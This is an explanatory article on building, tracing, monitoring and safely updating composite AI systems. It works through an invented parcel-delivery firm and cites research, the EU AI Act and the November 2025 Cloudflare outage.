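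The firm then compares end-to-end outcomes and finds the stage where each delay began. In these invented figures, each late parcel is counted once, at the stage that first delayed it.

| Late parcels per 1,000 | Centre | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Held because of an unmatched address | 5 | 10 |
| Postponed by the optimiser | 10 | 70 |
| Late on the road | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 120 |

Most of the gap arises in the optimiser, but an earlier component may be the cause. To check, the firm can replan past days using measured driving times instead of forecasts. If Hillside's postponements fall sharply, the travel-time model needs attention. If they don't, the optimiser is probably postponing Hillside's parcels because they cost more to deliver, and the firm has to decide how much it will pay to treat the district better.

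Small groups need more days of data. To estimate a 12% late rate to within about four points, with 95% confidence, the firm needs roughly 260 parcels, or more if bad weather delays many at once. District averages can also hide poor results for a smaller group, as the figures for women hid those for mothers. The firm should check flats and houses separately before concluding a district is fine.

Once the parcel firm knows what it wants to change, it can make the requirement a hard constraint or penalise breaking it. A post on a BMJ blog argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they force people to state their values and how much each should count. The firm can do this by running the optimiser with several limits on the gap between districts. In this example, Centre has 700 parcels a day and Hillside has 300.

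| Largest gap allowed (invented) | Daily cost | Late in Centre | Late in Hillside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | £4,000 | 28 (4%) | 36 (12%) |
| 4 points | £4,040 | 35 (5%) | 27 (9%) |
| 1 point | £4,200 | 35 (5%) | 18 (6%) |

Halving the gap costs £40 a day and makes seven more Centre parcels late. Closing most of the rest costs another £160. The firm should report both the money and the extra late parcels, because a total cost doesn't show who bears it.

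If the firm instead charges the optimiser a penalty for each point of the gap, the optimiser picks the four-point plan at any penalty between £10 and about £53. Choosing £20 or £40 would therefore make no difference on this day. On a snowy day, though, narrowing the gap might cost £500, and the optimiser would accept the penalty and leave Hillside waiting. A hard constraint would still apply, but the optimiser might find no permitted plan. Penalties suit inconveniences that the firm is willing to trade against cost, while hard constraints suit requirements it would keep whatever the cost.

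Hard constraints can cause unfairness too. Dwork and Ilvento describe quotas that no method can meet while treating equals alike. For example, suppose a firm must choose 100 people from 300 equally able candidates, and half of those chosen must come from a group of 50. Everyone in that group gets a place, but only one in five of the others does. Like the nine-hour rule, a limit on the gap applies only to the plan, not to what happens on the road.

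### Who answers for a result that nobody chose

Hillside's parcels are late three times as often, though no team at the parcel firm decided that they should be. The forecasting team met its target for average error, the routing team minimised cost, and every rule worked as written. If each team answers only for its own component, nobody has to explain the delays.

Before the system goes live, the firm should therefore name one person who is responsible for the results of the whole system. That person needs the authority to change any component's objective, rules or data, and to stop the service. The component teams remain responsible for their own contracts and for disclosing known weaknesses, such as a shortage of logs from one district. The firm remains responsible for delays even if it buys the travel-time model from a supplier, because the supplier doesn't control the firm's rules or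 optimiser weights.

The Liver Advisory Group had the power to change the liver scheme, and the public had been consulted. Even so, the 2015 objection didn't lead to a change in the cap before the launch, and Narayanan and colleagues found no clear explanation. A 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* investigated found that doctors could not override her score and that she had no way to appeal. At the parcel firm, the person responsible should have to give written reasons in response to objections before launch. Customers also need someone who can examine and correct individual decisions, which is possible only if the firm has recorded what each component contributed to them.

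## Recording and tracing decisions across components

In an invented case, a customer complains that a parcel promised by 14:00 arrived at 14:21. Every component at the parcel firm has a log, but the language model's log is organised by delivery note, the travel-time model's by pairs of addresses and the optimiser's by van, so nobody can tell which forecast or rule was used for this delivery. The firm needs a decision record, which links what every component received, returned and used for one decision.

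### What each component should record

| Component (invented) | What to record | Question the record helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Version, facts received, rules that fired, rules skipped and why | Did a rule not apply, or did it lack a fact? |
| Travel-time model | Version, inputs, forecast and high estimate | Was the forecast wrong or only uncertain? |
| Route optimiser | Version, settings, status, objective value, optimality gap, slack in each limit | Could there have been a better plan? |
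| Language model | Version, settings, full prompt, retrieved text, tool calls and their results, output | What text could have influenced the output? |
| Dispatcher | What she saw, what she changed and when | Did she have the information she needed? |

Skipped rules are worth recording because a rule can be skipped either when it doesn't apply or when the data it needs is missing. For example, a rule that adds time for hospital deliveries may not fire because the building is a house, or because nobody entered the building type. A log of only the rules that fired would look the same in both cases.

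The optimiser's status shows whether it proved its plan the best or ran out of time, and the optimality gap bounds how much better another plan could be. A constraint is binding if the plan leaves no slack in it, but in routing a constraint can affect the plan without being binding. For example, a shift planned at 535 minutes is five minutes under the nine-hour limit, but the limit may still have ruled out another stop. The firm can check by solving the problem again without the limit.

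For the language model, the firm should save the retrieved text itself or a fixed version of it, because a link won't preserve what the model retrieved if someone later edits the document.

### The record for one late parcel

Each of these records needs its own identifier and a list of the records it used, so that software can start from the late parcel and work backwards. One number per parcel isn't enough to link the records, because a single optimiser run plans all 1,000 of the day's parcels.

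| Time | Record (invented) | Content | Records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:04 | N1: language model, version 7 | Hospital parcel: note reads "Ward 6, goods entrance"; building type left blank | None |
| 06:05 | N2: language model, version 7 | Late parcel: no special instructions | None |
| 06:15 | L1: rule set, version 41 | Fired: late parcel due by 14:00. Skipped: 10 extra minutes at hospitals, because the building type was blank | N1, N2 |
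| 06:24 | F1: travel-time model, version 23 | Hospital to next address: 9 minutes, high estimate 14 | None |
| 06:31 | O1: route optimiser, version 12 | Time ran out with a permitted plan; 10,560 driving minutes for all vans, gap at most 3%; 5 minutes at the hospital; late parcel planned for 13:54 | L1, F1 |
| 06:33 | C1: rule set, version 41 | Route passed every check | O1 |
| 06:50 | A1: dispatcher | Approved without changes | C1 |
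| 14:21 | V1: van log | 30 minutes at the hospital, 11 minutes to the next address, late parcel delivered | A1 |

The van reached the hospital on schedule. It arrived at the next stop 27 minutes late because the hospital stop took 25 minutes longer than planned and the next leg took 2 minutes longer. The forecast was slightly low, but the actual figure was well within its high estimate. The main problem traces back through the route and the skipped rule to a note from a different customer, so a record limited to the late parcel's data would not have included that note.

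Each fact needs two recorded times, one for when it became true and one for when the system received it. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (Chethan, 2026) gives the example of a factory machine that overheats at 09:44, half an hour before an engineer decides to rework a part. She could have taken the heat into account only if the reading had reached her system before she decided. At the parcel firm, a bridge might close at 06:10 but not appear in the traffic data until 07:20. If only the first time were recorded, the dispatcher's approval at 06:50 would look careless.

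Chethan, who works at Siemens, used shared identifiers to link information about whether data passed its checks, where it came from, which version was current, and what people decided. The test system combined eleven industrial data sources, but all the data was simulated, so the design still needs a trial in a working factory.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting logs, measurements and traces from software. A trace follows one request through a system and consists of spans, each recording one operation. If every component passes on the same trace identifier, ordinary monitoring tools can assemble much of a decision record automatically. A span can also link to several others, which suits an optimiser run that draws on 1,000 delivery notes.

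Tools from different suppliers can read each other's spans only if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines names for model calls, agent operations, inputs and outputs, and measurements. For example, the field `gen_ai.operation.name` holds the type of operation.

These names may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the software company TrueFoundry's blog, reports that the OpenTelemetry project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still marked "Development" there, with no official release by 21 August. Under an earlier copy of the conventions, developers of existing tools should keep the older names as the default and let users opt in to the newest ones. Two components in one system can therefore use different names for the same thing, so the firm should record which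 version of the conventions each component follows.

*Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025) criticised the conventions for concentrating on calls to language models and lacking comprehensive support for agents. The conventions have since gained spans for agents, which the database company Greptime (2026) describes. The conventions still concern generative AI, so the parcel firm has to choose its own names for a skipped rule or an optimality gap.

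Moshkovich and colleagues also showed why an agent system needs a trace for every run. They ran a calculator built from language-model agents on 50 problems, five times each. On standard mathematical expressions, its accuracy didn't vary between runs, but the number of model calls did, with a standard deviation averaging 45% of the mean. A trace of one run may therefore not explain another run on the same input. In their survey of 38 practitioners, 77% struggled to find the root causes of problems.

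### Noticing silent degradation

A decision record is useful only once somebody knows there is a problem to look up. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, that had a documented cause and either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff. Silent degradation, which occurred in 51% of the incidents, took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The average leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so the true delay is probably longer.

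In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index using a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so software can compare meanings. The system still used the old model for queries. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search component returned as many documents as before and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The investigation began nine days later, after a user complained. An alert on the similarity score could have caught the change much sooner.

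Problems can take a long time to show up in final outcomes, especially for small groups. Suppose the share of late parcels rises from 4% to 6%, and delays are independent. With 1,000 parcels a day, that is 20 extra late parcels, more than three times the normal daily variation of about six. A district with 50 parcels a day would have only one extra late parcel a day, and the increase would take about 20 days to stand out as clearly. The firm should therefore also watch values passed between components, such as the share of blank building types, which could jump on the first day.

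Having a language model judge each run may not help detect failures. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on customer-service agents that often stopped before finishing a task (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 2026). The judge, a mid-sized open model, labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance.

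### Five patterns for containing failures

Paul and Nandy tested five patterns for detecting or containing failures in a system with six components. They injected 23 kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each kind with and without each pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, stops waiting for the component and sends a prepared fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 (89% fewer) | Under 2 ms; fallback responses for 30 seconds after it trips |
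| Quality gate | Scores an output before the next component uses it, such as how relevant retrieved documents are | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request allowance | Share of simultaneous requests affected fell from 78% to 28% (64% lower) | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validator | Checks meaning, such as whether a value is plausible or a reply answers the question | Caught 81% of semantic errors that had passed format checks | 80–150 ms |
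| Typed interface | Enforces an explicit data type wherever components exchange data | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per interface |

An ordinary circuit breaker monitors error codes and timeouts. Paul and Nandy recommend that it also monitor output quality, because a failing AI component usually reports success. When speed matters, they suggest that a quality gate log the problem and raise an alert without delaying the response. The firm would then learn of faults sooner, but it would still need runtime blocking for outputs that could do serious harm.

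With three or more of the patterns in place, average recovery time fell 71%, from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. The comparison was with unstructured monitoring, which is a weak baseline. Many teams already retry failed calls after increasing delays, and the experiment didn't measure how much the patterns add to that.

The other figures are also limited. Repeating one fault 100 times gives a good estimate of how a pattern handles that fault, but little evidence about faults outside the 23. All the trials used one test system, built around a language model and document search. A circuit breaker would probably help the parcel firm when its travel-time model crashes, because a crash is the same problem in any software. The 73% for quality gates is a poorer guide, because it depends on having a score that falls when quality falls, and the firm would have to find such scores for its own forecasts and routes.

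### Finding which component to fix

The late parcel's record contains a blank field, a skipped rule and a slightly low forecast. The firm can find out which of these contributed to the delay by using the replacement tests described earlier, correcting one component's output at a time.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a reranker chose one. Paid online workers corrected each component's output, and workers in other tasks judged the resulting captions. The test used 1,000 images.

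| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. Some corrections made captions worse. When workers corrected only the words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%, because the language model couldn't always form sensible sentences with the right words and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

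The full procedure cost $1,850. It works only where people can read and correct what passes between components. Because it simulates near-perfect repairs, a real improvement to the reranker would probably gain less than 15.8 points. The captioning system is very old, but the method doesn't depend on the type of model.

For the late parcel, the firm can correct the record, replan the morning and simulate the drive using the measured times. Suppose the hospital rule is also wrong, adding 10 minutes when this hospital needs 25.

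| Correction (invented) | Planned arrival | Simulated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13:54 | 14:21 |
| Building type filled in | 13:58 | 14:15 |
| Rule adds 25 minutes | 13:54 | 14:21 |
| Both | 13:56 | 13:58 |

Filling in the building type alone makes the rule fire, but the rule adds too little time. Correcting the rule alone changes nothing, because it doesn't fire without the building type. The parcel arrives by 14:00 only if both corrections are made.

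Now suppose the firm repeats this for 1,000 deliveries on hospital routes, of which 10% are late. Fixing the language model (A) cuts the late share to 9%, fixing the rule (B) leaves it at 10%, and fixing both cuts it to 4%. Assuming that no correction makes a punctual parcel late, the 100 late deliveries divide as follows:

- 10 need only fix A, because those hospitals take no more than 10 extra minutes
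- none needs only fix B
- 50 need both fixes
- 40 have other causes

A team that tried fix B by itself would see no benefit and might discard it, losing the five percentage points it would have gained after fix A. To divide the credit, the firm can average each fix's contribution over both possible orders, which gives its Shapley value:

credit for A = ½ [(10 − 9) + (10 − 4)] = 3.5 points

credit for B = ½ [(10 − 10) + (9 − 4)] = 2.5 points

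The credits add up to the full six-point improvement, but they can mislead a firm that can make only one repair. Fix B has a credit of 2.5 points but would achieve nothing alone. The firm should therefore refer to the original four rates when deciding what to repair. With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten, so the analysis of a large system has to start with the components that directly use each other's outputs.

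### Automatic attribution in agent systems

Correcting outputs by hand takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in a failed run. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on logs from multi-agent systems. Naagarajan and Streif report that, in the first results, models correctly identified 25.5% of the decisive steps on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

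In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) raised these figures to 55.2% and 29.3% using Claude Opus 5. Some of the gain came from organising the log. On the easier part, the same model was right 46.4% of the time with the raw log, 48.8% when consecutive steps by the same agent were grouped, and 52.0% with a graph of which outputs later agents had used. It reached 55.2% when it could build the graph to suit each run and look up details in the log.

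The best result was only 11 more correct answers out of 125 than with the raw log, so the exact gain is uncertain. Grouping helped older models much more, raising Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4%. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) also cites *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) for the finding that full traces and reproducible environments improve attribution. Both results support recording links between components when the system runs instead of guessing them afterwards.

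The labels in these benchmarks are a weak point. Annotators may reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, according to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time in the data they examined. In most of the failures in their own collection, the agent had abandoned the task. These failures had no single bad action, so by convention the label went on the point where the agent gave up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, naming the last step did little better than chance.

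Deliberately causing failures is one way to label their causes more reliably. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects an error, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on its single-agent runs as nearly saturated and tests only on runs with several agents. Natural failures may be harder to trace than injected ones.

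Canale and Soulis's benchmark uses no labels. It restores a simulated retailer's back office to its state before the chosen step, replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then subtracts the success rate when the agent repeats its original action, because some runs would succeed on a second try anyway. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The sample was too small to rank the models reliably, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any of them.

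A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action caused the failure. An extra van could have got the late parcel there on time, even though the number of vans didn't cause the delay. Being good at diagnosing failures also didn't guarantee being good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards, but it was the weakest of five models at intervening during a run.

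A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states were identical but did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

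Comparing copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, so the parcel firm should replay some ordinary mornings without changes and check the results against the original records. To do this, it needs to save random seeds and the responses of outside services. It should also limit the optimiser by the amount of search rather than by seconds, because a faster or less busy computer could find a different plan in the same time.

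### What a readable rule trace leaves out

The rule set's trace for the late parcel accurately records that the planned arrival was 13:54, the limit was 14:00, and the route passed. A manager who read only this trace would conclude that the system had worked, because it shows why the rule set approved the route but not why the planned arrival was 13:54 when the hospital stop alone would take half an hour.

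A trace can also leave out what a person needs to challenge a decision. Suppose the firm refuses a customer same-day delivery because a model estimates a 31% chance that she will be out, and the rule's limit is 30%. The trace shows only that the estimate exceeded the limit. To challenge the decision, she needs to know which facts produced the estimate, whether they were correct and why the firm set the limit at 30%. The firm can test whether a fact mattered by changing it and running the model and the rule again. For example, if she was at home for a visit that the driver recorded as a miss, correcting that entry might lower the estimate to 24%.

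The trace also does not explain why the optimiser chose this route over the other permitted ones. To find out, the firm can rerun the optimiser with an alternative imposed, such as requiring the parcel to arrive by 13:00. If total driving time rises by 12 minutes, the firm can tell the customer that the earlier delivery would have added that much driving. This explains the choice only in terms of the stated objective, and the customer may reasonably object to that objective.

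### Storage, privacy and the EU AI Act

Recording everything can take a lot of storage when one component calls another many times. If the optimiser requests 20 million forecasts in a morning and each takes 100 bytes to record, the forecasts alone need 2 gigabytes a day. The final plan uses only about 1,030 of them, which take about 100 kilobytes. The firm can save those in full, along with the traffic data and the model version, and recompute any other forecast if someone asks about it.

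The firm should keep records for a random sample of ordinary deliveries as well as for every complaint. If it kept records only for late parcels, it could not find out whether the hospital rule was skipped just as often on punctual routes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of agents in which failures to verify work often appeared in successful runs too.

A complete decision record is also a privacy risk because it brings together door codes, medicine deliveries, times when people are out and drivers' movements. OpenTelemetry's tools may leave out the most sensitive text by default. In Greptime's OpenAI example, the software records prompts only if someone switches this on. But without the prompt, the firm may be unable to explain why a note was misread.

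The firm can keep the notes in a separate store, with stricter access and earlier deletion, and put only a random reference in the decision record. A plain hash, which turns text into a fixed scrambled code, would be unsafe for short secrets, because anyone with the hash of a four-digit door code can try all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. After the firm deletes a note, it can still see which model version processed it and what fields were extracted, but it can no longer rerun the model on the note.

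Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out what traceability their system's purpose requires.

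Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. The parcel system could count as high-risk if it assigned routes according to drivers' individual behaviour, because the Act lists that kind of task allocation among its high-risk uses. If a supplier hosts the travel-time model, the supplier will control some of the logs, so the firm should secure access to them in the purchase contract.

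Six months of records may not be enough to find a slow fault. The UK's liver allocation score disadvantaged cancer patients for its first three years. The parcel firm can delete individual records on schedule but keep monthly totals, such as late parcels by district and blank fields by model version, for much longer. The totals take up little space and contain no door codes, although totals for very small groups could identify someone.

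## Changing one component without breaking the others

Monthly totals by model version can show that an update made deliveries worse, but only after customers have waited for the parcels. Change management should find the problem earlier. This is harder in a composite system because an update can pass all of its own team's tests and still cause problems for the components and people that had adjusted to the old version.

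In an invented example, the parcel firm texts each customer the arrival time that the travel-time model forecasts, and counts a delivery as late if the van comes after that time. The old model's forecasts run 5 minutes high on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. A new model has no bias and a standard deviation of 4. For a bias b and a standard deviation s, the root-mean-square error is

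√(b² + s²)

which falls from 7.8 minutes to 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the share of late deliveries is Φ(−b/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. That share rises from 20% to 50%.

The forecasting team has nearly halved its error, but late deliveries have more than doubled because the old bias had provided unplanned slack. The firm can restore that slack with a rule that adds 4 minutes to the delivery time in each text.

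| Forecast (invented) | Added slack | Average margin | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 5 min | 20% |
| New | None | 0 min | 50% |
| New | 4 min | 4 min | 16% |
| Old | 4 min | 9 min | 7% |

Customers get an earlier time and fewer late parcels when the firm uses both the new model and the slack. If it uses the new model without the slack, half the deliveries are late. If it adds the slack but keeps the old model, the van arrives 9 minutes early on average, when the customer may not be ready. The firm therefore has to release the two changes together, and withdraw them together if something goes wrong.

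### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes a very similar case, in which a model learns to compensate for a badly calibrated input, then performs worse when somebody corrects that input without warning. The paper calls the general problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". During training, the weight a model gives to one input depends on all the others, so adding, removing or improving one can alter how the model uses the rest.

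Rules and optimisers don't retrain themselves, so a person has to notice when their settings no longer fit. For example, the firm chose its 30% limit for refusing same-day delivery by looking at one version of the model that estimates how likely a customer is to be out. If a retrained version gives everyone slightly higher estimates, the unedited rule will refuse more customers.

Sculley and colleagues also warn about corrections that one team builds on top of another team's model. Each correction depends on the model's current errors, and after several layers, improving any one part can make the whole system worse. The 4-minute slack is one such correction, and the next forecaster will need a different value. It would be more robust to put the high estimate from the travel-time contract in the text message. If each version's high estimate is calibrated, about 10% of deliveries will be late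 whichever version is running.

An undeclared consumer is a program or person that uses a component's output without the owner's knowledge. At the parcel firm, a clerk might keep a spreadsheet that reads the logged forecasts, subtracts 5 minutes because they run high, and tells pharmacies when to expect the van. Once the update corrected the forecasts, the spreadsheet's times would be 5 minutes too early, and the forecasting team wouldn't know to warn the clerk. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access. If every program needs its own key to read the forecasts, and each key belongs to a named person, the team has a list of people to ask before making a change.

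### When retraining the other models doesn't help

Retraining every model that depends on a changed one doesn't always fix the problems the change causes. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model has been retrained on the new outputs. The paper calls such an update a self-defeating improvement.

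Their test system finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. One model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more, so software can convert disparity into distance and build a three-dimensional picture for the detectors. The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second version did better on the model's own test, with an average error of 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the first. They then retrained the detectors on each version. In the table, a higher score means better detection.

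| Detector | With the original disparity model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Pedestrians, trained at all distances | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, trained only within 20 metres | 30.5 | 34.2 |

The improved model had a lower average error because it was more accurate within 20 metres, but it was less accurate beyond that distance, where most of the cars were.

The drop for pedestrians had a different cause. The new disparities were better within 20 metres, the only range tested, but the detector also trained on more distant pedestrians. Their shapes had become noisier, which made the detector worse at recognising near ones. When the researchers removed the distant examples from training, the improved model helped, but the score only returned to about its level with the old disparities.

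Wu and colleagues describe other ways an improvement can backfire. The receiving model may be too simple to use the better input, or may need more training data than it has. Two components' errors may also cancel out. If the parcel firm's forecasts are a minute too high for each leg and its planners leave out a minute of parking at each stop, the planned shift is about right. Correcting only the forecasts would then make the planned shift too short.

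The results come from one case study, and the size of the effect depended on the detector. A second detector design also got worse at finding cars, but its pedestrian score on the same measure barely changed. The study therefore shows that self-defeating improvements happen, but not how common they are.

### When a supplier changes the language model

Language models change more often than most components, usually on the supplier's schedule. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines systems that use a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, keeping two prompts fixed while swapping in successive versions of each model. One prompt asks for a grade directly. The other asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a list of questions, and software converts the ratings into a grade. The table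 gives the share of grades that exactly matched a human's on one of the study's two test sets.

| Model update | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Qwen 3 (8B) | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |

The GPT update made results much worse with one prompt and better with the other, so testing the model on its own could not have predicted the update's effect on a system built on it. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical averages, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Overall improvements also hid new errors. With the direct prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than its predecessor but wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases its predecessor had graded correctly.

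Suppliers also withdraw models altogether. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) analysed 3,933 code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that appeared to move an application off a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live application and 45% as planned work with no mention of a fault, so a late change doesn't necessarily mean the application had visibly broken.

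In about 8% of the genuine changes, the failure had been silent because the application caught the error and carried on. One such application identified every dog as a golden retriever. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. Applications that already had a software layer for switching between models were no more likely to be repaired before the shutdown.

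Developers given longer notice tended to act earlier. Between 79% and 98% of changes came late for the retired Anthropic models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, compared with about 14% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Replacing that service required rewriting code rather than just changing a model name, which may also have encouraged developers to plan. The sample excludes projects that never replaced the retired model.

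### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. A learned model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and customers write rules that use the score, for example to block bots. The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it considers. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot.

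*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, part of work to make queries more secure and reliable. The query that built the feature file didn't specify a database. Once the permissions were wider, it also returned entries from a second database, so the file filled with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reading the file had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software had no code to handle the error.

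Customers on Cloudflare's newer proxy, the software that passes on their traffic, saw error pages. On the older proxy nothing crashed, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers' rules for blocking bots worked as written, so they also blocked many genuine visitors. The parcel firm's contract requires the marker "unknown", never a zero, to prevent this kind of failure.

Engineers were upgrading the database in stages, and only the upgraded parts produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received a new file that could be good or bad, so it kept recovering and failing. This pattern, together with an unrelated failure of the company's status page, led staff to suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, restored an earlier version, and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

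Cloudflare upgraded the database in stages, but this didn't contain the damage because each file went to the whole network at once. The company already released software in steps, starting with its own employees, but it sent configuration changes across the network within seconds. On 5 December, another configuration change took down 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

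The table sets the outage against the steps of a release procedure.

| Step | Effect it could have had on the November outage |
|---|---|
| Manifest of all versions | No prevention, but a quicker diagnosis, because the list would show what had just changed |
| Impact analysis | Prevention, if the map included the query that builds the file |
| Test of whole decisions | Prevention, if the test built a file from the changed database and scored requests with it |
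| Shadow running | Prevention, if a proxy that served no customers had loaded each file first |
| Staged release of the file | Errors for a small share of traffic, then a halt |
| Automatic rollback | A return to the last good file in minutes instead of hours |

Staged release is the most dependable of these because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the fault. In a post about its completed repairs, Cloudflare (2026) describes a system that packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Its software now also rejects a file it cannot read and keeps using the previous one. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but the post doesn't mention replaying the fault to check.

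### Releasing a combination

The parcel firm's manifest is a single file that lists the exact version of everything that can change a decision.

| Item (invented) | Release 118 | Release 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Version 7 | No change |
| Prompt for reading notes | Version 15 | No change |
| Travel-time model | Version 23 | Version 24 |
| Driving logs used for training | To 30 June | To 31 August |
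| Road map | September edition | No change |
| Rule set | Version 41 | Version 42, which adds 4 minutes to times in texts |
| Route optimiser and its settings | Version 12 | No change |

Every decision record should carry the release number. Youngblood and colleagues give each component of their platform an explicit version, so an old combination of components can keep running beside a new one while some components are being adapted to a changed interface.

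A supplier's model belongs in the manifest too, but its behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and keeping a few canary cases, inputs whose answers would reveal a change in the model. The parcel firm could send the same 50 delivery notes every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's.

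For the impact analysis, the team uses the component map to trace everything that receives output from each changed item, directly or indirectly. It asks each owner whether the contract still holds and whether anyone has tuned a setting to the old output. For release 119, this would identify the text messages, the clerk's spreadsheet and the nine-hour rule, the last because forecasts that ran high had been giving drivers a hidden margin.

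Next, the team replays past mornings with both complete releases and compares the results case by case. Suppose a different update reduces misread notes from 40 to 30 per 1,000. If the old version had read 18 of those 30 correctly, the update fixes 28 errors and introduces 18. The firm might accept that if the 18 notes were for ordinary parcels but refuse it if several were for medicines.

The replay has to use the exact combination that will go live. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that kept revising itself after deployment. In one configuration it accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Together they reversed its balance between the two kinds of error. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision didn't undo the damage. Such a fault is easier to find in a small batch of changes. The parcel firm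 should therefore release changes together only when they depend on each other, as the new forecast and the slack do.

In shadow running, the new release processes the live inputs each morning, but its outputs go to a log instead of to the vans. The team has to make sure the new release cannot send texts or change shared data. On the routes the vans drive, the firm can compare both versions' forecasts with the measured times, and it would soon see that half the arrivals came after the new forecast. The new release will also plan routes that nobody drives, which the firm can only simulate.

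A staged release then gives the new version control of three of the 30 vans, which together make about 100 deliveries a day. If the firm had forgotten the slack, about 50 of those deliveries would be late instead of 20, and a rule to stop the release at 35 late deliveries would probably halt it on the first day. Since one traffic jam can delay all of a van's parcels, the firm should also compare these vans with the others on the same day.

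Mixing versions within one optimisation would spoil that comparison. The new forecasts are 5 minutes lower on average, so the optimiser would treat the three vans as faster and give them more work. The firm should instead choose one district and plan its routes separately.

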